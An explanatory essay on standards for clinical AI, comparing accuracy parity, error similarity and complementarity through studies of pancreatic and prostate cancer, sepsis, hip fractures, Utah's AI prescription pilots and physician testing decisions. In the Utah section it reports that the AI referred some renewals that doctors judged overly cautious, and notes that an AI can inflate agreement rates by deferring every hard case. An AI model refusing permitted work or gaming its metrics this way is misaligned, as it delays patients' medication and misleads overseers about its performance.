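# Should clinical AI match clinicians or make up for their mistakes?

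## What it means for a clinical AI to match clinicians

A clinical predictive system is software that estimates a diagnosis, a risk or a future event for an individual patient. Some systems analyze images, such as CT scans or photographs of the skin. Others use the vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions in a patient's record. Before a regulator approves a system, its developers commonly run a reader study, in which the system and a group of clinicians assess the same cases. If the system does as well as the clinicians, it is usually said to have reached human parity.

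Matching clinicians can refer to at least three standards, and a system can meet one while failing the others. Which one to require depends on whether the system is meant to do a clinician's job or make up for a clinician's mistakes.

### Two systems and how researchers score them

The first example is a system that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Researchers trained it for *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection using standard of care* (2025), also known as the PANORAMA study, and compared it with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on the scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had the cancer.

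The second estimates risk from records. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version across 227,091 hospital encounters, about 3% of which involved sepsis.

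A hospital must choose a threshold to turn a score into an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags at that threshold. Wong and colleagues set sensitivity at 60%, so the model flagged 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag, and it ranged from 83% to 96% across four health systems. Because sepsis is rare, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had it, even with this specificity.

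Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1. The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems. In PANORAMA, the AI's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88.

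All these numbers depend on a reference standard, the evidence researchers treat as the truth when they score the answers. PANORAMA used microscopic examination of tissue and at least three years of follow-up.

Many comparisons also use a non-inferiority test, which a system passes if it is worse than clinicians by no more than a margin fixed in advance. PANORAMA's margin was 0.05 of AUC, and its system passed easily because it outscored the radiologists. A system can also pass with a lower score than clinicians. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a 2025 study of 252 patients, the software had an AUC of 0.91 against the radiologists' 0.95, but it passed because the investigators had accepted a difference of 10%.

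None of these measures records what happens to patients afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found that using such imaging systems has not been shown to shorten diagnostic delay or improve survival.

### Three things that parity can mean

A clinical AI is most commonly said to match clinicians if it is right at least as often as they are, whichever cases it gets wrong. PANORAMA tested for this.

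A stricter requirement is that the system goes wrong on the same cases as clinicians, or at least in the same recognisable ways. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) uses the term "equal but different performance" for cases where the system makes as many errors as clinicians, but on different patients. Image-reading systems have learned to treat a marker on the X-ray film as a sign of pneumonia, a mistake no radiologist would make. Some errors are also more dangerous than others, so a system can make fewer errors than clinicians and still put patients at greater risk.

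One of Oakden-Rayner's own examples is a system that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, but only 0.77 among patients without one, who had not yet been treated.

Parity can also mean agreement with clinicians' answers, whether or not those answers are right. Researchers sometimes test for agreement because they have little else to measure. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma et al., 2025) sets out a plan to test a prostate cancer system on patients from three trials. Doctors do not generally take a biopsy when the MRI scan looks clear, so for between a third and two thirds of the patients in each trial there was no firm evidence either way. The plan therefore tests for "interchangeability", which means that the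 system must agree with the diagnoses reached in ordinary care at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of 0.05. For patients without a biopsy, that diagnosis is the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. If those radiologists miss a cancer, the system gets credit for agreement if it misses the cancer too, and is marked down if it finds it.

An invented example shows how much these requirements can differ. Suppose a clinician and a system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients, and each is right on 900. If their errors fall on the same 100 patients, they never disagree, and choosing between their answers cannot beat 90% accuracy. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on about 10 patients, and choosing the right answer every time they disagree would give about 99%. If they share no errors, it would give 100%. These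 percentages are upper limits on what choosing between their answers could achieve. The table adds two systems whose accuracy differs from the clinician's.

| The system's errors | System's accuracy | Errors shared with the clinician | Same answer as the clinician | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician's 100 | 90% | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 100, independent of the clinician's | 90% | about 10 | 82% | 99% |
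| 100, none of them the clinician's | 90% | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| The clinician's 100 and 50 more | 85% | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The first three systems are equally accurate, so readers of a study that reported only accuracy could not tell them apart. The fourth repeats all the clinician's errors and is less accurate, but it would score higher than the flawless system on a test that measured only agreement with the clinician.

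The best possible combination is only an upper limit, because nobody knows at the moment of decision which party is right. If their errors are independent, the clinician and the system disagree on 180 patients, and each is right on 90 of them. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would bring the total to 900 on average, the same as each achieves alone. Reaching even 95% would require picking the right answer in 140 of the 180 disagreements, or 78%. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) use the term complementarity for a human and an AI doing better together than either does alone, and they distinguish two reasons this may not happen. Sometimes the errors overlap too much, or one party is too far ahead, for any combination to help. In other cases a combination could help, but the human trusts the AI on the wrong cases.

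Real systems can also match clinicians' scores while giving different answers. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, published in 2026, compared licensed software with radiologists' routine readings for 959 patients, 830 of whom had significant cancer. The software was right for 84.0% of patients and the radiologists for 85.9%, and their AUCs did not differ significantly. But their suspicion scores agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.388, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sensitivities and specificities imply that the software missed about 39 more cancers than the radiologists and raised about 21 fewer false alarms, so the two were not equivalent for patients with cancer. Accuracy was also a poor measure here because cancer was so common in this group that flagging every patient would have scored 86.5%, higher than either.

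### Why the clinicians' score is hard to fix

The worked example assumed that the clinician gave 900 correct answers. In a real comparison, someone has to measure that number, and the result depends heavily on how they measure it.

Whether a clinical AI matches clinicians depends on which clinicians it is compared with. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) discusses IDx-DR, a system that checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes. Reported sensitivities for board-certified ophthalmologists under similar conditions range from 33% to 73%, so a system with a sensitivity of 50% would do better than some of them and worse than others. The IDx-DR trial instead used fixed thresholds, a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, so it didn't have to choose which clinicians to match.

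Whether an AI matches clinicians also depends on the information the clinicians have. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the group behind the interchangeability plan, compared the same AI with radiologists in two settings. The AI did better than 62 radiologists who read 400 cases for the study, with an AUC of 0.91 to their 0.86. On 1,000 cases, it was about equal to the readings radiologists had made in routine practice, when they knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the radiologists. The study readers had averaged a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%, both well below routine practice. Some of that gap may have other causes, since the 400 cases were only a subset of the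 1,000 and the routine readings had helped decide who got a biopsy.

Researchers can choose test conditions that favor either the AI or the clinicians. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* includes a comparison of each kind. In one, 33 readers had only a CT scan made without contrast dye and the patient's age and sex, and the AI's sensitivity for the main form of pancreatic cancer was 34 percentage points above their average. In the other, the researchers gave a pancreatic specialist the clearer contrast-enhanced scan to estimate an upper bound on what an expert could do.

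Doctors do not write down a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, so there is often no clinician's answer to compare with the model's. Matching clinicians on sepsis depends partly on whether the model detects it before they do. Wong and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. When they counted only the model's scores from before that order, its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

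After choosing the readers and the conditions they work under, evaluators still have to combine the readers' results into one benchmark. Simple averaging can set that benchmark too low, because clinicians differ in how readily they call a case positive. Suppose two readers are equally skilled, but one flags cases freely and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, while the other flags sparingly and has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Averaging each measure gives 77.5% on both. On the standard statistical model, in which suspicion scores for positive and negative cases follow two overlapping bell curves, an equally skilled reader who balanced the two measures would score about 83% on both. A system that scored 80% on both would therefore appear to beat the average reader while being less skilled than either of them.

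A systematic review cited in *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) found this kind of averaging, or measures derived from it, in at least 70% of publications comparing humans with AI models. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer argue that the averaging consistently makes clinicians look worse than they are. They propose a remedy from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools results from many studies. The analyst treats each reader as a small study, fits one curve through all the readers' results, and compares the area under that curve with the AI's AUC.

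Oakden-Rayner and Palmer then reanalyzed some of the field's most cited papers. In a study that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, the AI's AUC was 0.94, while the curve for the 22 dermatologists gave 0.97. Only four of the 22 did worse than the supposed average dermatologist. The original paper on CheXNet, which detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, reported a significant lead over radiologists. In the new analysis, the AI had 0.77 and the radiologists 0.73, but with four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the radiologists' true figure could plausibly lie between 0.66 and 0.83. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer call the evidence for a difference "not compelling".

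Their figures are rough. For most of the papers, they read the data off published charts by eye, and a reader who only answers yes or no gives just one point on the curve, so they use a model to estimate the rest. The objection to separate averages does not depend on the exact values. It matters less where clinicians already grade their suspicion on a scale of five or more levels, as radiologists do for prostate MRI, because each reader then has their own curve.

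Finally, the score depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored a locally trained version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters, testing the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. That spread is about twice the gap between AI and radiologists in PANORAMA or PI-CAI.

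The ground truth may also include clinicians' own judgements. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that no clinician suspected was not counted. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* assumed that patients with a clear MRI and no biopsy were free of cancer. If the radiologists had missed a tumour in one of these patients, their reading was scored as correct, and the software was scored as raising a false alarm if it flagged cancer.

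People who accept these difficulties still disagree about what a system should do. Some think it should match clinicians in accuracy, and perhaps also in the kinds of mistakes it makes. Others think it should complement clinicians by being right about the patients they misjudge. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys designs based on this idea, including deferral, where the system passes some cases to a human. The third position is that the more accurate party should decide alone. Steyvers and Kumar give its starting point when they ask why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a human should take part at all if always following the AI would improve the decision.

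## The case for requiring AI to match clinicians and to fail as they do

Requiring an AI to be as accurate as clinicians protects patients from worse care than they get now. Also requiring its errors to be similar to clinicians' errors would make them easier to manage, because hospitals and patients already know what clinicians' errors look like.

### Why clinicians set the minimum

If a hospital replaces a clinician's judgement with a less accurate system, some patients will be harmed who would not have been under current care. This is the main argument for requiring AI to match clinicians' accuracy, and it would apply to any new test or drug.

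It is also hard to say what other standard a hospital could use. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a radiology department in Copenhagen that began using software to diagnose knee arthritis from X-rays. On the first day, the software misclassified its first patient. The team had spent almost a year planning and had tested the software on local patients, but it had not decided how many mistakes to accept. Human error rates gave the team a benchmark. In earlier research, clinicians' yes-or-no diagnoses of knee arthritis had differed from those of experts 10% to 14% of the time, and the software's 13% error rate fell within that range.

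Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, expect hospitals in general to reason this way and to adopt AI once it makes fewer errors than clinicians, without waiting for it to be perfect. Utah officials took a similar approach to a pilot that began in January 2026, in which Doctronic's AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. They had to consider whether the system should work only when it has access to a patient's existing health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. If doctors often renew without the full record, requiring it for the AI would set a higher standard than current care.

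But few hospitals know how accurate their current care is. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) notes that routine checks on clinicians' accuracy are rare outside a few programmes, such as the UK's screening for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease. So "no worse than current care" tends to mean no worse than a small group of clinicians in a study.

Some patients currently get no care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. If a patient's antidepressants run out because no doctor is available, a system slightly less accurate than a doctor could leave that patient better off. Equal accuracy is a sensible minimum when the AI would replace a clinician, but it can be too strict when no clinician is available.

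### Why the kind of mistake might matter

The argument for AI that errs as clinicians do starts from the fact that doctors already know a lot about clinicians' mistakes. According to Liu and colleagues, 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. The abnormality is faint, or the reader does not search the whole image, or finds one problem and stops looking for a second. Hospitals can prepare for such mistakes with second readers and follow-up scans. A doctor can explain to a patient that a fracture was barely visible, and a named professional is accountable for the miss.

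AI systems do not get tired or stop searching halfway through an image, but they make other kinds of mistakes. A skin cancer system may learn to look for the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Holm and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at low risk of death. Hospitals routinely sent those patients to intensive care, where they did well, so asthma looked protective in the data. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged some of the patients who most needed treatment.

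Philosophers have turned this worry into an argument about "strange errors". Suppose an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and an AI in 990. The oncologist now judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI classifies her as ineligible. If only the track record counts, the AI's answer is better justified.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys invented a character called Roger to show that the track record may not be enough. Roger looks at photographs and identifies the cubes. He is almost always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. These mistakes barely affect his score, but they would make most people wonder whether he knows what a cube is and trust his other answers less. People can usually ignore what kinds of mistakes other people make, because they make the same kinds themselves and can assume that nobody will be wildly wrong. The argument is that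 they cannot assume this about machine learning. Image classifiers do make mistakes like Roger's. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

An error counts as strange if people would miss its trigger or think it irrelevant, and would also find the answer wildly wrong if they knew the truth. Such errors happen because people and models rank the possible answers differently. Someone who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, since the two look alike, but a model's next-best answer may be nothing like an elephant. Nobody can therefore predict what the next strange error will look like, which makes it hard to guard against. It is also hard to blame anyone for the error, since blame normally requires that someone could have foreseen it.

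The argument does show that counting errors leaves something out, but it is a much weaker case for requiring AI to make errors similar to clinicians'. One proposal is to approve only models whose answers never stray more than a set distance from the truth, but no finite number of tests can prove that a model meets this standard. The rule would also exclude some models in favour of less accurate ones with more ordinary mistakes, which is hard to defend when accuracy matters more to patients. Many medical systems answer only yes or no, which leaves little room for a wildly wrong answer. The risk is clearer for a system that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses and might label a brain tumour as meningitis.

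### The hip-fracture audit

Even a yes-or-no system can make mistakes that clinicians find baffling. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. In the main comparison, the software and five radiologists read the same 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The software's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At the chosen threshold, the software had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, compared with 94.5% and 97.5% for the best radiologist.

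After the hip-fracture software passed the test of equal accuracy, the researchers carried out an algorithmic audit to look for the worst mistakes it could make. Liu and colleagues describe this method, which borrows from safety engineering, and use the software as an example.

Auditors first write down what the system is for and which outcomes would be unacceptable. They then map the steps of care before and after the system gives its answer, list what could go wrong, and rank the risks. In the hip audit, each risk got a score from 1 to 4 for severity and another for frequency. Auditors can also score how likely staff are to notice a failure, but the hip audit omitted this score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures.

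After gathering the data and documentation, the auditors examine the system's errors one by one for patterns, compare its performance across groups of patients, and may test it with altered or unusually difficult inputs. Depending on what they find, the developers might retrain the system, and the hospital might supervise it more closely, restrict its use or withdraw it.

The hip-fracture software made ten errors: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. A radiologist reviewed them and found abnormal bones more often than expected. The team then searched all 400 X-rays for similar cases and found six, with either severe deformities or Paget's disease, a disorder that distorts bone. The software was wrong on half of these, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. Six cases are too few for a reliable error rate, and the researchers presented the result as a possible weakness to investigate.

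Another of the missed fractures was badly displaced, meaning the broken parts had moved well out of line. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner calls it "an extremely obvious fracture". A standard breakdown of the results would not have revealed the problem, because the software's AUC for both moderately and severely displaced fractures rounded to 1.000, higher than the radiologists'.

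The researchers looked for an explanation in heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The software seemed to rely on a curve along the inner edge of the bone, which radiologists also use, but rarely on the outer edge. The displaced pieces may have lined up by chance to look like an unbroken curve. This explanation is still a guess, because there was only one such case and heatmaps are known to be unreliable.

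The radiologists' misses were less serious than they appear from the percentages. They could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" or "no fracture", and both "likely" answers included a request for further imaging. Only "definitely fracture" counted as a detection, so the radiologists had requested another scan for some of the fractures they "missed". When "likely fracture" also counted as a correct detection, their AUC rose to 0.985. The software had a single threshold and no option to request another scan.

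It also failed in a way that would be very odd in a radiologist who moved from Adelaide to California. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, its AUC was still 0.980, but at the same threshold its sensitivity fell to 75%, so it missed one hip fracture in four. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back above 95%.

The audit is good evidence that equal accuracy is not enough to make a system safe, but it also weakens the claim that nobody can foresee unfamiliar errors. If further testing confirms the problem with abnormal bones, hospitals could stop using the software for those patients. Unlike a tired clinician, a system that developers have locked gives the same answer to the same X-ray every time, so any pattern that auditors find will persist.

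The displaced fracture is more worrying because it fits no pattern and suggests no rule for excluding patients. An audit of 400 X-rays will also miss many rare failures. A failure that affects one X-ray in 1,000 has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing.

### What patients and staff will forgive

Supporters of requiring AI to make errors similar to clinicians' can also point to patients' reactions. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where AI was assessing mammograms alongside radiologists in a trial. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. They found human error understandable, but most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes.

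Two of the women were worried that a fault in an AI could cause the same miss again and again, while a radiologist who has a bad day misses only a few cancers. Making the AI's errors more human would not solve this, because a blind spot that the software shares with one radiologist will affect patients at every hospital that uses it.

Staff in Copenhagen were also stricter with AI. After the first patient was misclassified, Lenskjold and colleagues asked their department how often humans and AI could acceptably be wrong about knee arthritis. The 44 answers averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. These averages exclude one respondent who would have accepted 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise them to about 11.7% and 8.4%, narrowing the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. The software's error rate of 13% exceeded the average staff would accept from AI, with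 or without that respondent.

Both studies are small. In the Swedish study, only 16 of the 63 women invited agreed to an interview, and those who did had high trust in healthcare. More importantly, the findings support requiring AI to be more accurate than clinicians, which is different from requiring it to make similar errors. The Swedish interviewers compared a doctor's miss with an AI's, but did not distinguish cancers that a radiologist might also have missed from obvious ones. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate an AI that was wrong as often as humans but in different ways, but do not answer the question. Many of the Swedish women would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do, which suggests that a better record could outweigh their discomfort.

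### How regulators apply the requirement

Regulators mostly test for accuracy. In the United States, developers bring most medical AI to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the evidence often includes a reader study, in which clinicians assess cases with and without the software. The developer must also state the intended use, including the disease and the patients. None of this requires the software's errors to resemble a clinician's. When the University of Adelaide announced the hip-fracture audit in 2022, it noted that existing laws and regulations did not address the risk of unexpected errors in high-performing systems.

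Non-inferiority margins allow a system to pass even if it is less accurate than clinicians. If a study allows a system's sensitivity to be five percentage points below the clinicians', the system could miss 50 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease and still pass. Small losses in accuracy can also add up when each new product is compared with the last. If five successive products were each two points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth would be ten points below the original standard.

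A fixed threshold, such as the one in the IDx-DR trial, avoids this drift and suits a system that gives its result without a specialist reading the images. However, someone has to decide what level is good enough, and an overall threshold does not show which patients the system misses. If the required sensitivity is just over 75%, a system could pass while missing almost a quarter of patients with the disease, including some of the most severe cases.

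Utah's prescription pilots rely heavily on agreement with doctors. Doctronic's system can renew about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but it cannot start a new drug or renew controlled substances. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the state was impressed by a company study of urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99% of the time, although its diagnosis matched in only four cases out of five. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a plan for doctors to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI's approvals and denials, and on any harm the company learns about.

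Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the reviewing doctors considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. These figures imply that doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases.

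The results also include a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts the recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors approved. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first wanted more information before approving, so the second review could only raise the rate. The second doctor sided with the AI in about two thirds of those cases, which also shows how much doctors disagree with one another.

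A separate Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, covers psychiatric drugs and requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If doctors disagree with each other more often than that, an AI might fail even though its decisions were as good as theirs. An AI can also raise its agreement rate by referring every difficult case to a doctor. Referring too many can make patients wait longer for medication, but TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah officials told the public they welcome overcaution in a new system.

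The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board that agreement rates alone do not show that the Doctronic system is safe. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. The objection is reasonable because a system can agree with clinicians in most cases and still make rare but dangerous mistakes. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

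Utah does collect some evidence on the kinds of mistakes the AI makes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had also rated its AI's disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, and none of the reported cases was above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings come from the company, but they are more informative than the agreement rate because they account for possible harm to the patient.

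### When matching clinicians means copying their mistakes

Agreement with clinicians is a good test only if the clinicians are right. A 2021 example concerns knee arthritis, the same condition as in Copenhagen. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays using a scale from 1957. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, which could suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

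In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a system on X-rays to predict the pain patients reported rather than the grades radiologists gave. The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the system's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the pain therefore seemed to come from damage that was visible on the X-ray but did not count towards the grade.

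If the researchers had trained the system to reproduce the grades, it would have learned to overlook the same damage. Testing the system they built for agreement with radiologists would also have penalised it in the cases where it added something. The study shows that an AI can disagree with clinicians because their standard leaves something out. It does not show that patients would get better treatment, and reported pain is not a direct measure of joint damage. Lenskjold and colleagues also have doubts about their own error rates, because experts still debate whether the X-ray criteria for knee arthritis reflect patients' actual condition.

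Holm and colleagues object to the comparison with doctors for a different reason. They argue that a doctor is the wrong comparator for judging an AI's mistake when a patient seeks compensation. An AI reaches its answers by a different process, so a mistake that would be obvious to a doctor does not show that the AI malfunctioned. Comparing it with another AI does not work either. Two systems that each detect 97% of patients with a cancer may miss a different 3%, so missing a cancer that the other found does not prove that a system is defective. Holm and colleagues propose compensating injured patients without requiring proof of fault.

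Compensating patients without proof of fault answers part of the case for similar errors, because it then matters less that nobody could have foreseen a strange error. But it does not prevent the injury or weaken the case for equal accuracy.

Whether an AI should make the same kinds of errors as clinicians also depends on who checks its answers. Suppose two systems each miss 50 of 1,000 fractures. The first misses obvious fractures that radiologists usually see, and the second misses faint ones that radiologists also tend to miss. If a radiologist reviews every X-ray and catches 90% of the obvious fractures but only 20% of the faint ones, five missed fractures remain with the first system and 40 with the second. The first system is much safer here because its errors are less like the radiologist's.

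That advantage depends on the radiologist examining the X-ray. Holm and colleagues doubt that clinicians will catch most AI errors in daily practice, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. A reviewer may also lack the information to spot a mistake. Utah's doctors used what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known about it.

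If nobody reviews the X-rays, both systems miss 50 fractures, and the argument for AI that makes the same errors as clinicians becomes stronger. Hospitals already plan for faint fractures. Up to 10% of patients with suspected hip fractures get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and have further imaging. Hospitals are less likely to have a plan for an obvious fracture that their software misses, and the delay in treatment may do more harm if the injury is severe.

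Even then, errors like clinicians' justify only a limited loss of accuracy. If a system with strange errors missed 20 fractures and one with errors like clinicians' missed 50, the second would be the better choice only if each strange miss did more than two and a half times as much harm as each familiar one.

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, with a doctor authorising every renewal. In the second phase, the company plans to check only 10% of cases. If the AI made a particular dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, those checks would find it about once in every 10,000 renewals. By then, about nine other patients would have received the wrong decision without a doctor seeing it.

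## The case for building AI for the patients clinicians misjudge

When a clinician checks every answer, a system is safer if its mistakes are ones the clinician will catch. Some researchers think developers should plan for this from the start by building a system for the patients clinicians misjudge and accepting that it may do worse with everyone else.

### Why a less accurate system can be more useful

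Engineers usually train a system to be as accurate as possible on its own, even if it will work alongside people. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) argues that this overlooks what people can contribute. A system with limited data or capacity will make some mistakes, so it should concentrate on the cases people find hard and make its mistakes where people are reliable.

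Suppose clinicians see 1,000 patients, 800 with routine problems and 200 with difficult ones. They are right about 98% of the routine patients and 60% of the difficult ones, so they make 96 mistakes, 80 of them in the difficult group. A system with the same accuracy in each group would match the clinicians, but giving it the difficult patients would still leave 96 mistakes. A second system is right about only 85% of the routine patients but 90% of the difficult ones. On its own it would make 140 mistakes, so it would fail a test of equal overall accuracy. But if it handles the difficult patients and clinicians keep the routine ones, the total falls to 36.

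Building AI for the patients clinicians misjudge works only if clinicians' mistakes cluster in a group that someone can identify in advance. Some evidence suggests that mistakes are unevenly distributed. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) cites error rates of 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as radiology and dermatology, and around 15% in many other areas of medicine. Many of medical AI's best-known successes are in the visual specialties, where doctors already do well. A study of more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, described by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, also suggests that doctors in the same field treat similar patients differently partly because some are more skilled, and not only because they prefer different styles of care.

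Neither finding tells a developer which patients to build for. That takes a comparison of doctors' judgements with what happened to individual patients.

### Whom doctors test for a heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) made such a comparison using 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. It examined how doctors decided whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. Missing a blockage can be fatal, but the definitive test is expensive and carries risks including stroke and kidney failure. In this test, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. Doctors sometimes order a stress test first, which monitors the heart during exercise.

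The hospital's doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. About 15% of the tested patients then had a blockage treated, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict that result from up to 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, such as age, main symptom, past diagnoses and earlier lab results. They sorted a separate group of patients by predicted risk and checked which of them the doctors had tested.

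Over-testing was fairly easy to establish because the test results were known. Among tested patients, 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 55% of the highest tenth. For the lowest-risk fifth, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained. About 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life, a common limit for good value. The average was about $90,000, so the hospital's testing would have seemed sensible from the average alone.

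It is much harder to show that doctors tested too few patients, because nobody knows what a test would have found in someone who never had one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Doctors' past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data, and the patients they chose to test differ from the rest, often in ways the record does not capture.

Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, but this figure may overstate their failings. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 more positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Doctors could see how ill a patient looked, and they often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the model lacked. When the researchers added ECGs for the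 patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all the untested patients in the highest-risk group.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, rather than guessing the missing test results. Under commonly used clinical rules, doctors should consider testing if the chance of a serious cardiac event or death in that period is above 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups, which made up about 0.9% of untested patients.

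The researchers tested whether doctors had recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. They excluded everyone who had received an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the high-risk patients who remained, 4.3% still had a serious event or died. Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients.

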